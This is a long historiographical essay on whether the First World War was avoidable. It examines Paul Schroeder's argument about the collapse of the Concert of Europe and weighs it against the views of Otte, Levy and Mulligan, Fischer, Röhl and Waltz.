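Schroeder thought Russia's aims mattered more than when and why it mobilised, which historians have mostly argued about. In his view, any peaceful settlement had to give Austria-Hungary some satisfaction by imposing serious penalties on Serbia and effective limits on its future conduct. Russia was determined to prevent this, even though its own security did not require it and many Russians thought the Serbs were dangerous troublemakers. Its leaders worried about their prestige in the Balkans, public opinion and national honour. If great powers always refused one another satisfaction for such reasons, no crisis could end peacefully unless one side gave way altogether.

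Russia's actions were more varied than this. On 24 July its ministers agreed to ask Vienna for more time and to advise Serbia to leave its fate to the great powers rather than resist an invasion it could not stop. At the same meeting they approved in principle a mobilisation against Austria-Hungary. Two days later Sazonov went through the ultimatum with the Austro-Hungarian ambassador and said he could accept most of the demands if Vienna changed some of the wording. On 29 July the tsar proposed sending the dispute to The Hague, and that night he cancelled an order for general mobilisation after receiving a telegram from Wilhelm II. The next day Sazonov spent almost an hour persuading the tsar that war had become inevitable, and the tsar gave the order again.

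Sazonov's conversation on 26 July is the best evidence against Schroeder's verdict on Russia, because it dealt with the penalties Serbia might have to accept. Ministers in Vienna refused to negotiate over the text, so no one found out how much he would have conceded. But his position was weak because Russia had already begun its preparatory military measures that day, and they alarmed Germany more than his flexibility reassured Austria-Hungary.

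According to Schroeder, France did not act to preserve the system because it neglected the duty to restrain an ally as well as an opponent. When Germany told Russia to stop, the Russians took it as a threat, but the same demand from France would have made them consider fighting alone. A government that promises its support in advance loses this influence and lets its ally decide whether both of them go to war. But an ally held back too often may look for another partner, which France greatly feared by 1914.

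The Franco-Russian alliance obliged France to fight if Germany attacked Russia, or if Austria-Hungary did so with German support, but not if Russia entered a war to protect a Balkan state. In 1912, however, the Russian ambassador in Paris, Alexander Izvolsky, reported that Poincaré had promised French help if Germany intervened in an Austro-Russian war over the Balkans. Poincaré later disputed Izvolsky's reports. If they are roughly accurate, they support Schroeder's charge that France gave Russia a free hand that year.

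Schroeder conceded that France gave no explicit blank cheque in July 1914. But during his visit to St Petersburg, Poincaré urged the Russians to be firm and reminded the Austro-Hungarian ambassador that Serbia had friends in Russia and that Russia had an ally in France. On 30 July his government advised Russia to be more cautious. Otte quotes Poincaré's diary, in which he attributed that advice to "the ambiguous attitude of England". France could not be certain of British help, so it did not want Russia to appear the aggressor.

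This small episode is good evidence for the duty Schroeder described. Since 1906, Grey had kept Britain's promises to France vague and conditional so that the French would not provoke Germany. In the last days of July, the French held Russia back a little because they were unsure of British support, but too late to affect Russia's mobilisation. France had left Russia in much less doubt about its own support, and Germany had done the same with Austria-Hungary.

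### The twenty-five days

The ultimatum reached Belgrade twenty-five days after the assassination. In that time no government called for a conference, a joint inquiry into the murders or a collective approach to Belgrade or Vienna. Schroeder considered this the best proof that almost nobody cared about the system any longer. In less than three years, three wars in the Balkans and the Near East had threatened to become general, and he found the powers' inaction "almost incomprehensible". He called the usual explanation pitifully inadequate. It holds that vague Austrian assurances lulled Britain, France and Russia into thinking that nothing rash would happen.

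The reports that reached the Foreign Office in London support him on this point:

- **9 July.** Sir Maurice de Bunsen, the ambassador in Vienna, passed on his Russian colleague's view that an Austro-Serbian war would mean a general European war.
- **13 July.** The embassy in Berlin reported a consensus in Germany for standing by Austria-Hungary.
- **16 July.** De Bunsen warned that Austria-Hungary would use force unless Serbia complied immediately and unconditionally.
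- **18 July.** Sazonov let the British know that Russia might answer an ultimatum with military precautions.

Grey therefore had a week's notice of roughly what was coming. He first raised the matter on 24 July, in a Cabinet preoccupied with Ireland.

Grey did try to ease tensions early in the crisis. On 6 July he promised the German ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, that he would use all his influence to reduce difficulties between the powers, and two days later he urged the Russian ambassador to reassure Germany. He said that the thought of the murders leading to a general war made his hair stand on edge. Otte calls these conversations "a form of early intervention". That seems generous, since Grey proposed nothing that Vienna or Belgrade would have had to answer. But on 9 July he also told Lichnowsky that he would continue his policy from the Balkan crises, and would keep to it more closely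 the greater the risk of war became.

Grey apparently meant to wait until the dispute became acute and then bring the ambassadors together, as he had in 1912. He trusted the Concert too much, perhaps because he gave the London conference too much credit for keeping the peace then. Schroeder's word "indifference" describes the foreign secretary poorly, though it may fit much of the Cabinet.

The comparison with 1912 also makes twenty-five days look less extraordinary. The London conference opened ten weeks after the First Balkan War began, and the powers had needed about three weeks of negotiation to agree to hold it. In early July 1914 they had no Austro-Hungarian demands to discuss, but Serbia's promise of 1909 entitled them to insist together on a serious investigation in Belgrade. No power suggested one, not even Austria-Hungary, which had the most obvious reason to ask. Its ministers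 had decided on 7 July that they did not want a diplomatic success. The silence therefore reflects Austria-Hungary's plan for war as well as the other powers' passivity, and Schroeder attributes too much of it to their passivity.

### Grey's proposals

Once Grey had seen the ultimatum he became very active. Counting an earlier suggestion, he made five proposals in under two weeks.

| Date | Proposal | Response |
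|---|---|---|
| 20–22 July | Direct talks between Austria-Hungary and Russia | The Russian ambassador was doubtful, and Poincaré opposed them |
| 24–25 July | Mediation by Britain, France, Germany and Italy | Germany would help between Austria-Hungary and Russia, but not between Austria-Hungary and Serbia |
| 26 July | A conference in London of Grey and the French, German and Italian ambassadors, with no active military operations in the meantime | Italy and France accepted; Russia would accept if direct talks failed; Germany refused |
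| 29 July | Austria-Hungary to occupy Belgrade, then stop and accept mediation | Germany urged it on Vienna, which would not halt its campaign |
| 31 July | The four powers to obtain full satisfaction for Austria-Hungary while preserving Serbia's sovereignty and territory; everyone to suspend military preparations | Germany said that Russia's mobilisation had ended the chance of a peaceful solution |

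Grey modelled the conference on the one he had chaired in 1912–13, but he left out Austria-Hungary and Russia, the two great powers most directly involved. Otte, who generally defends him, counts this as a mistake. Earlier conferences had included all the powers. Grey never explained why this one would not, and the exclusion left Austria-Hungary more room to pursue its war. Vienna also had reason to expect a hostile majority in the smaller group. Italy was formally an ally but disliked the attack on Serbia, so Germany might have been the only member on Austria-Hungary's side.

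Germany's defenders have emphasised such defects. In *The genesis of the great war in the light of official documents*, a wartime pamphlet written to justify German policy, Helfferich attributes the idea of four-power mediation to the French ambassador in London and says that it was doomed from the outset. A more serious objection was that Russia could have continued to call up troops while the ambassadors talked. On 26 July Sir Arthur Nicolson, the senior official at the Foreign Office, told Lichnowsky that the main thing was to prevent active military operations. Germany's war plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly, and Grey admitted in his memoirs that continued Russian mobilisation during the talks would have put Germany at a disadvantage.

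Bethmann Hollweg gave a different reason at the time. On 27 July he told Lichnowsky that Germany could not summon Austria-Hungary before a European court in its quarrel with Serbia. On the same day, according to the Austro-Hungarian ambassador in Berlin, the German government assured Vienna that it did not support the British proposals it was passing on. Germany objected to the central principle of the Concert, that the other powers had a right to decide such matters. Bethmann Hollweg began to press Vienna hard to accept mediation only in the early hours of 30 July, after Grey had warned that Britain might not stay out of a wider war.

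In 1915 Grey wrote that Germany's refusal "decided the fate of peace or war for Europe". If he was right, the Concert could still function until one side destroyed it, and Schroeder's account is wrong on a central point. The timing of Austria-Hungary's declaration of war strongly supports Grey's view. Conrad's army would not be ready to invade Serbia until about 12 August, and he would have preferred to wait. But Berchtold wanted war declared on 28 July, and he told the emperor that the Entente might otherwise try again to arrange a peaceful settlement. He probably would not have hurried if he had thought the Concert could no longer function.

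The Central Powers therefore prevented the powers from meeting, though it is less certain that a meeting would have achieved much. In 1821–22 Britain had pressed Russia's claims at Constantinople on its behalf, whereas Grey's proposals before 29 July asked Austria-Hungary to stop and talk but offered it nothing definite. The memory of the last conference also made leaders in Vienna less willing to accept another. At a council on 31 July the Austrian prime minister, Karl von Stürgkh, called the idea of a conference odious.

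In his message of 31 July, Grey promised Austria-Hungary satisfaction and added that if Germany and Austria-Hungary put forward a reasonable proposal that France and Russia rejected, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. He was now offering to protect the interests of a power in the opposing camp and threatening to abandon Britain's own friends. No other step by any government that month came closer to passing Schroeder's test. Grey sent the message eight days after the ultimatum, when Russia was already mobilising and Germany was about to follow.

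Otte doubts that Grey could have restrained Russia by threatening it earlier. The Russians would have asked for a firm commitment in return, and he had none to give. Sazonov also went ahead with mobilisation while assuming that Britain would stay out, so a warning to that effect might not have stopped him. This is a good answer to the charge that Grey failed to control Russia. It explains less well why he waited until the end of the month to offer Austria-Hungary something. An offer made before Russia's prestige was at stake would have done much less damage to his relations with Russia.

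### Does spreading the blame excuse the states that chose war?

Kronenbitter thinks some governments can be particularly responsible for the war even if every government broke the rules. He thinks historians should stop allocating "war guilt", but also that Serbia's conduct and the Entente's support for it do not excuse the leaders who steered Austria-Hungary, and with it Europe, into war. Some of those leaders took comfort in the idea that the war was inevitable. Hoyos, who had carried Vienna's request to Berlin, felt personally responsible, yet years later he tried to reassure Berchtold that the war would have come anyway.

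Schroeder replied that he was asking whether the rules that might have held back a general war still existed, not which powers were more to blame. One can ask this while believing that Austria-Hungary and Germany behaved worst, so the reply is sound as a defence of his method.

Schroeder did not always keep to it, though. He wrote that France and Britain failed the test "in lesser degree", and he called Serbia the most reckless state of all. Parker reports that he also judged Russia's leaders more reckless than Germany's. These comparisons of responsibility depend on what each government intended and what else it could have done. On those grounds, Pašić's government, which tolerated dangerous men and then offered arbitration, looks less reckless than the ministers in Vienna who decided on war and wrote an ultimatum to bring it about.

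## Could the war have been avoided?

Historians who believe that the powers could have kept the peace in 1914 usually argue from counterfactuals. They change one event, such as having Princip miss or Grey warn Germany earlier, and ask what would have followed. In "Embedded Counterfactuals and World War I as an Unavoidable War" (2004), Schroeder asked what would have had to be true for peace to last, and whether the governments of 1914 could have brought it about. Goertz and Levy (2005) included a version of the essay in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, alongside chapters by political scientists, some of whom saw the war very differently.

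Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, defends the usual method, arguing that it differs only in degree from ordinary history, which is full of unstated counterfactuals. For example, to judge how much Mikhail Gorbachev mattered to the end of the Cold War, a historian can infer what the other men who might have led the Soviet Union in 1985 would have done from their records.

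Schroeder accepted the logic but thought the method rarely worked in practice, because a big change makes the result impossible to work out and a small one makes hardly any difference. He gave two examples from France's war against a European coalition in 1798–1801. If Napoleon had died in it, so much would have changed that nobody could say what would have followed. If he had lost the battle of Marengo in 1800, as he nearly did, the war would have ended in much the same way.

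Schroeder proposed studying the counterfactuals already embedded in history. Statesmen constantly ask themselves what will happen if they do one thing or another. Historians also use counterfactuals in their explanations, often without noticing. A historian who writes that Germany and Austria-Hungary chose war, for example, implies that they had another way to protect themselves. Schroeder wanted historians to find these hidden assumptions and test them as strictly as they test anything else. The historian Niall Ferguson had proposed considering only the alternatives that people at the time are known to have considered. Schroeder thought this too narrow, and his own argument about 1914 depends on an alternative that almost nobody considered.

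### What the Central Powers should have done instead

Schroeder found that historians who blame the Central Powers were in effect giving them advice. Their advice was that Germany should have been more moderate, which would have loosened the alliances against it. It could also have relied on its economy, which was growing so fast that a few more years of peace would have made Germany the strongest power in Europe. Austria-Hungary should have reformed at home and given its nationalities a fairer share of power.

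Schroeder doubted that German restraint, economic growth or reform in Austria-Hungary would have prevented the war. He argued that Russia and France feared Germany mainly because of its strength and position, and that Britain valued its agreements with them because they protected its empire. If Germany had behaved well, the three governments would have taken it as proof that their policy was working. Economic growth offered Germany less safety than it seemed to, because more overseas trade meant greater losses from a naval blockade, which the British planned to use. Austria-Hungary's neighbours wanted its territory, so better treatment of their kinsmen there would not have satisfied them. Reform also gave Austria-Hungary's peoples more freedom to block taxes for the army.

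Schroeder's best point is that the advice to strengthen Austria-Hungary conflicts with the advice that Germany should have been more conciliatory. The Entente governments regarded Austria-Hungary as Germany's subordinate, so they would have seen a stronger Austria-Hungary as a stronger Germany, and the arms race would have sped up. A more conciliatory Germany would have restrained Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. Germany did this from 1910 to 1913, which improved its relations with Russia and Britain but made Austria-Hungary more desperate.

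Schroeder is less convincing about the simplest alternative, that Germany refuse the blank cheque. He argued that German leaders expected to lose their last useful ally if they did not support it. But Germany had discouraged Austria-Hungary from going to war in 1912 and again in the summer of 1913, and the alliance survived because Austria-Hungary had no other great power to turn to. Schroeder was right that historians who call the war avoidable must show that the alternatives would have worked, but he had to meet the same standard when he called it unavoidable.

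### The argument step by step

Schroeder did not number his premises in this way, but his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Peace among great powers does not maintain itself. In a crisis, governments have to do certain things to preserve it.
2. By 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary were losing ground under the existing rules, and the policies that historians recommend would not have changed this.
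3. The Central Powers were ready to risk a general war to reverse the trend, and the Entente powers were ready to fight one rather than let them.
4. A lucky escape at Sarajevo or a better-timed telegram would therefore have changed only the occasion of the war, unless it also changed what governments expected from the future.
5. Peaceful methods were nevertheless available. Only three powers would have started a general war for any reason, and they had long experience of settling the issues that divided them.
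6. In 1914 those methods required the powers to act together to secure Austria-Hungary's position.
7. No government considered this sensible. Each believed that a minister who put the common interest first would ruin himself at home and be a dupe abroad.
8. War was therefore unavoidable, because the steps needed to prevent it had become unthinkable.

Schroeder disagreed with people who think that any dispute could have set off a war in Europe. He pointed out that no power was willing to start a war over Alsace-Lorraine, colonies or the naval race. Russia would fight to keep other powers from controlling the Straits, or to avoid another humiliation in the Balkans like that of 1909. Germany would fight before its army became hopelessly inferior or its ally, Austria-Hungary, collapsed. Austria-Hungary would fight to remain a great power. These were old problems. Austria and Russia had been rivals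 since the 1760s but had fought each other only when Napoleon forced them to, and Prussia and Russia had a similar record.

Schroeder compared the powers to five trains racing close together, three of them on a possible collision course. The drivers of those three had run the race many times and knew when to slow down and which signals to give. They crashed because all five drivers had come to believe that anyone who slowed down would lose, and that others were responsible for safety.

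James Mahoney, a specialist in historical method who wrote the conclusion to Goertz and Levy's volume, diagrammed the logic of this argument. If suitable diplomacy is necessary for peace, then its absence is enough to produce war, and a change in how governments thought about foreign policy explains that absence. The reasoning is valid, so the conclusion depends on whether step 7 is true. Schroeder's main evidence for it is that nobody proposed joint action in the weeks after the assassination. But governments may fail to propose joint action because they are waiting, distracted or misinformed, as Grey partly was.

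Schroeder also supplied evidence that is awkward for his own argument. In the winter of 1913–14 a German general, Otto Liman von Sanders, took command of the Ottoman army corps at Constantinople, which Russia saw as a threat to the Straits. Russia protested, Britain and France supported Russia but also restrained it, and Germany promoted the general to a rank too high for the post. Schroeder called this traditional Concert diplomacy. If so, the powers still knew how to practise it six months before the war, but lacked the will to use it on behalf of Austria-Hungary. This claim is narrower and more believable than the one in step 7.

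### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The word "unavoidable" in Schroeder's title could refer to any of three claims, and evidence for one of them may not support the others:

- This war had to begin in the summer of 1914.
- Some general war was very likely before long.
- The peaceful choices that historians usually propose were not really available.

Schroeder wrote that, in an objective sense, the war could have been avoided until the day it broke out. He accepted that chance had played a large part in the July Crisis of 1914 and that ministers had considered and rejected other courses.

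Schroeder did think a general war was very likely, and step 4 depends on that claim. But any constant risk of war becomes a near certainty over a long enough period, so the claim needs a time limit. He never set one, saying only that peace needed to hold in 1914 and for "some indefinite but significant period" afterwards.

In another chapter of the same volume, the political scientist William Thompson built an index from four sources of danger: repeated disputes between rivals, the division of the powers into two camps, Britain's decline as the leading economy, and the share of Europe's soldiers held by its strongest land power. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average stayed mostly between 0.2 and 0.35 from 1815 to the early 1890s. It rose to 0.47 in 1905–09 and 0.67 in 1910–13. Thompson concluded that without Sarajevo something else might have led to the same result, but added that he did not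 mean "would have". Mahoney warned that Thompson had developed his theory with the First World War in mind, so the war is a weak test of it. The figures support the view that Europe was becoming more dangerous, but we cannot work out from them how many more crises it would have survived.

Schroeder mainly argued that the usual peaceful choices were not available. He meant that ministers could have taken other steps but would never have thought of them as reasonable. This is an unusual use of "unavoidable", because we do not normally say that people could not have avoided an act just because they were certain to choose it. His usage makes sense for explaining why peace failed, but it leaves open how much to blame those who failed to think of anything better.

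### A joint settlement over Serbia

Schroeder offered one alternative that he believed might have worked. After the murders, the great powers would have asked Austria-Hungary to hand its case over to them, investigated the plot seriously, and imposed whatever penalties on Serbia the findings justified. He noted as precedents that Russia had more than once let the Concert take up its Balkan grievances, and that the powers had repeatedly forced Greece and other small states to stop provoking the Ottoman Empire. In 1886, several of them blockaded Greek ports until Greece gave up preparing for war.

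Each government would have had to accept something it strongly disliked:

- Austria-Hungary would have had to give up punishing Serbia itself and trust its rivals to do it, although the London conference had left it to enforce the Albanian settlement alone.
- Germany would have had to make its support conditional on Austria-Hungary's cooperating, and accept that other powers could judge its ally's quarrel.
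- Russia would have had to help penalise a state it claimed to protect, and defend this to its own press.
- France would have had to tell Russia that it would not fight to shield Serbia from the findings, at some risk to the alliance.
- Britain would have had to press Russia as well, while depending on Russian goodwill in Persia and on the Indian frontier.
- Italy would have had to help steady a neighbour whose territory it wanted, and get nothing for it.
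- Serbia would have had to let foreigners question its officers, including the head of its military intelligence, with a real danger that the army would overthrow the government.

Enforcement would have been difficult. Serbia had no coast, so the powers could not have blockaded it as they had Greece. Financial pressure was probably their best option, because Serbia depended on French loans, so they would have needed France's cooperation. They also had little time. On 7 July ministers in Vienna decided on war, so an offer needed to arrive within about a week of the murders. A later offer could still have given Germany a reason to restrain Austria-Hungary, but Austria-Hungary itself would have been much harder to persuade.

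Schroeder illustrated the Austrian view by imagining a Kingdom of Ireland as a violent, German-protected neighbour on Britain's south-eastern border. Irish-trained gunmen kill the Prince of Wales, and the Irish press celebrates. He asked whether British leaders would have ignored this, and obviously they would not have. But the analogy also shows how much he was asking of Austria-Hungary, since it is hard to imagine Britain in that position waiting quietly while Germany and Russia helped to investigate the murder.

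Even a successful inquiry would have dealt only with the immediate crisis. Germany would still have expected to face much stronger Russian and French armies by 1917. To address this, Schroeder suggested an informal assurance, similar to Bismarck's Reinsurance Treaty, that France and Britain would not support a Russian attack on Germany. The idea is reasonable, since neither France nor Britain wanted such an attack, but German generals might not have relied on it.

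The list of concessions supports Schroeder's view that peace needed much more than one wise decision, but it may set the standard too high. The crises of 1912 and 1913 ended without a general war even though the governments held most of the same beliefs and no one had first secured Austria-Hungary's future. Europe may have needed to do only as much in July 1914 as it had done then. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF finds it discouraging that, more than a century later, scholars still cannot tell leaders what they should have done to avoid the war. That makes the ministers' failure easier to understand, but it does not prove that they could not have avoided the war.

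### Why 1914 and not 1912 or 1913?

In the 2014 Cambridge Blog discussion, Jack Levy said that what was different about 1914 was one of the most critical questions historians had left unanswered. Many of the usual causes of the war were also present in the earlier crises, so they cannot by themselves explain why those crises ended peacefully. Levy and William Mulligan took up the question in *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021), which compares the July Crisis with three Balkan crises of 1912–13. In all four, Austria-Hungary confronted Serbia or its ally Montenegro, and the same alliances could have turned a local war into a general one. Much of Europe's political system was roughly the same in each crisis, so comparing them can help identify what changed.

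| Crisis | What Austria-Hungary wanted | What Germany did | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 1912–13 | Serbia kept off the Adriatic coast | Promised support, then urged caution | Stopped backing Serbia's claim to a port |
| Spring 1913 | Montenegro out of Scutari | Supported pressure on Montenegro | Did not fight for Montenegro |
| October 1913 | Serbian troops out of Albania | Promised full support | Advised Serbia to comply |
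| July 1914 | War with Serbia | Promised full support | Mobilised |

German support alone cannot explain the outbreak of war, because Germany also promised support in October 1913 and that crisis ended without war. The most important difference was what Austria-Hungary wanted. In the earlier crises it made demands that Serbia or Montenegro could satisfy by withdrawing, but in 1914 it wrote its demands so that Serbia would refuse them.

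Russia had changed as well. Levy noted that it planned to enlarge its army by 40 per cent by 1917, and that the tsar had lost his moderate advisers early in 1914. The best-known was the prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, who had helped talk the tsar out of mobilising against Austria-Hungary in November 1912. The tsar dismissed him in February 1914. Personal contacts between the two monarchies had also lapsed. In February 1913 Franz Joseph had sent Prince Gottfried zu Hohenlohe to the tsar with a private letter, and the next month both sides began to reduce the extra troops on their common frontier. No one was sent on a similar mission in July 1914.

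In Vienna the greatest loss was Franz Ferdinand himself. The archduke disliked Serbia and was no pacifist. He had helped bring Conrad back to office, and in December 1912 he briefly favoured an attack, but by February 1913 he firmly opposed one. He sent word to Conrad that he did not want war with Russia under any circumstances, or so much as a plum tree from Serbia. He feared that a war between the Habsburgs and the Romanovs would destroy both dynasties, and he wanted to deal with Hungary first. As heir to the throne, with his own military staff and a friendship with Wilhelm II, he could influence policy with his objections. After his death the only important opponent of war in Vienna was Tisza, who gave way in mid-July.

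Levy and Mulligan concluded that a crisis would probably have ended differently if Franz Ferdinand had been alive. The record of 1913 makes this believable. He was alive during all three peaceful crises and dead by the one that led to war, but several other things had also changed by then, so their evidence is limited. His death removed an opponent of war and, as Lebow argued in his chapter for Goertz and Levy, also made Franz Joseph and Wilhelm II more willing to take decisive action. Nobody can say how much of the difference came from his absence and how much from anger at his murder.

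One way to separate the two is to imagine that Princip killed only Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, who was in the same car and whom Princip later said he had meant to hit. Vienna would still have had a murdered official and conspirators armed in Belgrade. The archduke would have been there to argue against war, though having just seen someone try to kill him and his wife, he probably would have wanted Serbia punished. But his views on Russia had not depended on liking the Serbs, so he might well have settled for demands that Serbia could accept.

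### Was the war only postponed?

Levy and Mulligan's finding gives good reason to reject the claim that war had to come in 1914. Schroeder never made that claim, but the finding does weaken his step 7. If the archduke's death helped to decide whether Vienna would seek a peaceful way out, the beliefs that ruled out peace were less widely and deeply shared than Schroeder thought. Schroeder could answer that the archduke was only opposing a war, and that nobody in Paris, London or St Petersburg was offering to secure Austria-Hungary's future. That is true, but Austria-Hungary could have put off a war without such an offer, as it had in 1913.

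The way historians ask the question may also affect their answers. Lebow describes an experiment in which he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked foreign policy experts about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The experts saw less room for chance when asked at what point a peaceful outcome had become inevitable than when asked at what point all the more violent outcomes had become impossible, although the two questions should logically have the same answer. Something similar may happen with 1914. Schroeder listed everything that a lasting peace required, which makes peace look almost impossible, whereas Levy and Mulligan asked what had changed since the last crisis that ended peacefully, which makes war look like the result of a few recent events.

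Whether a general war would have come later is harder to judge. Times Higher Education's *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives! A World Without World War I*, a review of a later book by Lebow, objects that chance decides the fates of individuals such as the archduke but has much less influence on large events such as Europe's rush into war. The warning is reasonable but assumes that Europe was rushing into war whoever governed in Vienna. Lebow thought a short delay might have prevented the war altogether, because within about three years Germany would no longer have been able to fight Russia and France together. Levy replied that German leaders knew this and would have found another pretext while they still could.

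The evidence from December 1912 counts somewhat against Levy. Wilhelm II met his generals and admirals on 8 December, and the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said that war was better sooner than later. On the Cambridge Blog, Röhl quotes the diary of an admiral who complained that Moltke had not drawn the obvious conclusion, which was to propose an ultimatum to Russia or France. Moltke's fear of Russia grew over the next eighteen months. Even so, Bethmann Hollweg wanted Austria-Hungary fully committed and Russia cast as the aggressor, so that German socialists would support the war. The German government could not easily have arranged both by itself.

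Austria-Hungary might have produced another crisis without German help. Schroeder thought the Austro-Hungarian plan of June 1914 to make Romania declare its allegiance was almost as likely to cause a general crisis as the ultimatum to Serbia. He was probably right that further crises would come and be dangerous. But Franz Joseph died in November 1916, and his heir, Franz Ferdinand, would then have become emperor. Franz Ferdinand wanted an understanding with Russia and a confrontation with Hungary, and either could have changed the Austro-Hungarian problem on which Schroeder's prediction of war depended.

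## How does the explanation compare with blaming Germany or the distribution of power?

Schroeder's explanation has two main rivals. Historians who follow Fritz Fischer trace the war to Germany's drive for world power. Political scientists who follow Kenneth Waltz trace it to the lack of any authority above states, which they think makes war recur whatever rules states agree on. Both rivals can explain much of what happened in July 1914 without reference to the Concert of Europe.

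### Germany's drive for world power

Fischer argued in his 1961 book that German leaders accepted the risk of a general war in July 1914 because they wanted Germany to become a world power, and that their war aims continued their prewar ones. In *War of Illusions* (1969) he went further and argued that they had been planning the war since December 1912. The Social Democrats had become the largest party in the German parliament in January 1912, and Fischer thought the landowners, industrialists and officials who ran the country hoped that success abroad would protect their position.

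Fischer's best-known document is a memorandum that the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, approved on 9 September 1914. Under its terms, Germany would weaken France so badly that it could never again be a great power, turn Belgium into a vassal state, push Russia back from the German frontier and dominate a customs union covering much of Europe. The memorandum shows how far German aims went once the war had begun. But it is weak evidence of why Germany went to war, because it dates from five weeks after the outbreak, when the German army seemed close to winning in France.

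The evidence from before the war matters more, and John Röhl, who found much of it, summarises it in the Cambridge Blog discussion. On 19 November 1912 the German foreign secretary told Austria-Hungary that it could count on German support in a war with Russia. Nine days later Bethmann Hollweg warned the prime ministers of the south German states that Germany might soon mobilise. Wilhelm II and his commanders withdrew the promise of support at a meeting on 8 December because they feared British intervention. At the same meeting the navy asked for a delay of eighteen months, until the widened Kiel Canal could take its largest battleships. The canal was ready in the summer of 1914. In October 1913 Wilhelm also told Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, that Belgrade would be bombarded and occupied if Serbia did not give way. He promised his support for this, moving his hand to his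 sabre as he spoke.

Röhl concludes that German leaders carried out a carefully laid plan in 1914 and badly miscalculated. Otte replied that they miscalculated because they had no plan. Bethmann Hollweg did not attend the meeting of 8 December 1912 and made fun of it, no systematic preparation for war followed, and Germany barely coordinated its policy with Austria-Hungary even in July 1914. Röhl himself has given up part of Fischer's argument. He thinks the commanders at the meeting were backing away from a war and did not set a date for another one.

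The case against Germany does not depend on its having planned the war, however. Jack Levy thinks that by late July Bethmann Hollweg preferred a local war, and even a continental one, to a peace that favoured Austria-Hungary, provided that Britain stayed out. If this is right, a generous offer from the other powers would not have satisfied him, and the state of the Concert hardly mattered. This is the most serious challenge to Schroeder from those who blame Germany. It is hard to test because nobody made such an offer until 31 July, when Bethmann Hollweg already expected Britain to fight.

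Some of Röhl's evidence also supports Schroeder's explanation. On 28 November 1912 Bethmann Hollweg explained that Germany had to stand by Austria-Hungary because otherwise it would have to fight later with a weakened ally, or none. He was afraid of losing his last partner, as Schroeder would have expected. Germany had also passed up better chances for war, and Parker reports that Schroeder stressed its neglect of the army until 1912–13. Germany was then training only about half of its eligible young men, while France trained about four-fifths. A government that intended to conquer Europe would probably have corrected this sooner. But Germany did expand its army in 1913, so the record before 1912 cannot rule out a later change of policy.

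Mombauer's *Guilt or Responsibility?* traces how historians' views of the war's causes have changed. By the 1930s most historians blamed impersonal forces. Fischer ended that consensus, and by the 1980s historians generally agreed that Germany bore more responsibility than the other great powers, although few accepted that the war was premeditated. Research on Austria-Hungary, Russia and France then complicated this view. Around the centenary in 2014, explanations that focus on one government fell out of favour. Hew Strachan, writing in History Today, thinks that opinion now leans towards shared responsibility, as it did in the early 1930s, but that international relations theorists still rely on Fischer.

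Schroeder said that most historians blamed Germany, which is less true now than when he began writing. This has not made his own explanation the majority view, because a historian can blame six governments and still believe that better decisions by any of them would have kept the peace.

### States without a common authority

In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Waltz argued that bad leaders and aggressive states may cause particular wars, but that wars keep happening because nothing exists to prevent them. Each state has to provide for its own security because there is no government above it. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, which here does not mean disorder. The steps a state takes to feel safer frighten its neighbours, and a state that trusts in common rules takes a risk that its rivals may not take.

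In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz argued that the members of each alliance in 1914 were roughly equal in strength, so none could risk losing a partner. If Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow or be left alone in the middle of Europe, and France and Russia depended on each other in the same way. The most reckless ally could therefore draw the others into war. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union were so much stronger than their allies that they could risk restraining them.

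The distribution of power is a strong rival explanation because it covers much of what Schroeder explained by decayed rules. France's fear of losing Russia, and Germany's of losing Austria-Hungary, follow from the number and size of the powers. Waltz would also expect a state to oppose the strongest power on the continent, as Britain did in 1914. Röhl relates that in December 1912 the British minister Lord Haldane told the German ambassador that Britain could not let Germany crush France and leave Britain facing a continent under one leader.

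The theory is much weaker at explaining change, because governments restrained their partners in 1821 and 1840 under the same basic structure. Waltz could point to the tighter alliances, much larger armies and loss of the small states between the powers by 1914, but these changes took place within a structure he described as constant. In a 1988 essay, he acknowledged that his theory did not explain why particular wars are fought, only "war's dismal recurrence through the millennia".

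### Schroeder's exchange with Waltz

In 1994 Schroeder attacked Waltz's approach in "Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory". Neorealism is the name for theories that explain international politics mainly by anarchy and the distribution of power. Waltz had argued that states in such a world tend to balance, meaning that they arm or ally against a threatening power. Schroeder replied that between 1648 and 1945 threatened states more often did something else:

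- **Hiding.** They declared neutrality or ignored the threat, as Prussia did for most of the years from 1795 to 1806.
- **Joining the stronger side.** Spain, Russia, Prussia and Austria all spent time as Napoleon's allies.
- **Transcending.** They tried to remove the danger through common rules and institutions, as in 1815.

A neorealist can answer that the other powers finally united and beat Napoleon in 1813–14. Schroeder thought they united only because Napoleon had made it impossible to live with him on any terms, though they had tried many times. The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Whether those facts count against Waltz's theory depends on whether it describes what individual governments do or what happens to all of them in the end.

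The political scientist John Vasquez used Schroeder's history as evidence that realism was failing as a research programme. Waltz (1997), in *Evaluating Theories*, answered that Vasquez had misunderstood how to test a theory. He argued that the final test of a good theory is explanation rather than prediction, and that a few contrary facts cannot refute a theory, partly because scholars need some theory to decide what the facts are.

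Waltz had a point. An economist's account of competition can be useful even if many firms behave foolishly, because the market punishes them later. But his answer makes it hard to say what evidence would count against his theory. It also doesn't explain why a peace that had survived several crises failed in 1914, which is what Schroeder wanted to know.

Schroeder later argued that Waltz had overlooked how the insecurity of anarchy drives states to seek order as well as power. People who live without police, similarly, have reason to organise a watch as well as buy weapons. Schroeder thought that statesmen had repeatedly sought both order and power. If he was right, anarchy alone cannot explain either the settlement of 1815 or the war of 1914. An explanation must also show why governments built common arrangements at one time and their own strength at another, and the distribution of power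 may still be a large part of the reason.

### Russia's growing strength

A third explanation, like Waltz's, focuses on power but covers timing in more detail. Levy calls the growth of Russian military power the most fundamental structural change in the decade before the war. Besides the larger army and new railways, Russia planned to enlarge its officer corps by 29 per cent. The Balkan Wars forced Austria-Hungary to keep more troops facing Serbia, leaving fewer to send against Russia. In Germany, Moltke decided that war was the only option after the war ministry refused him another expansion because of the cost.

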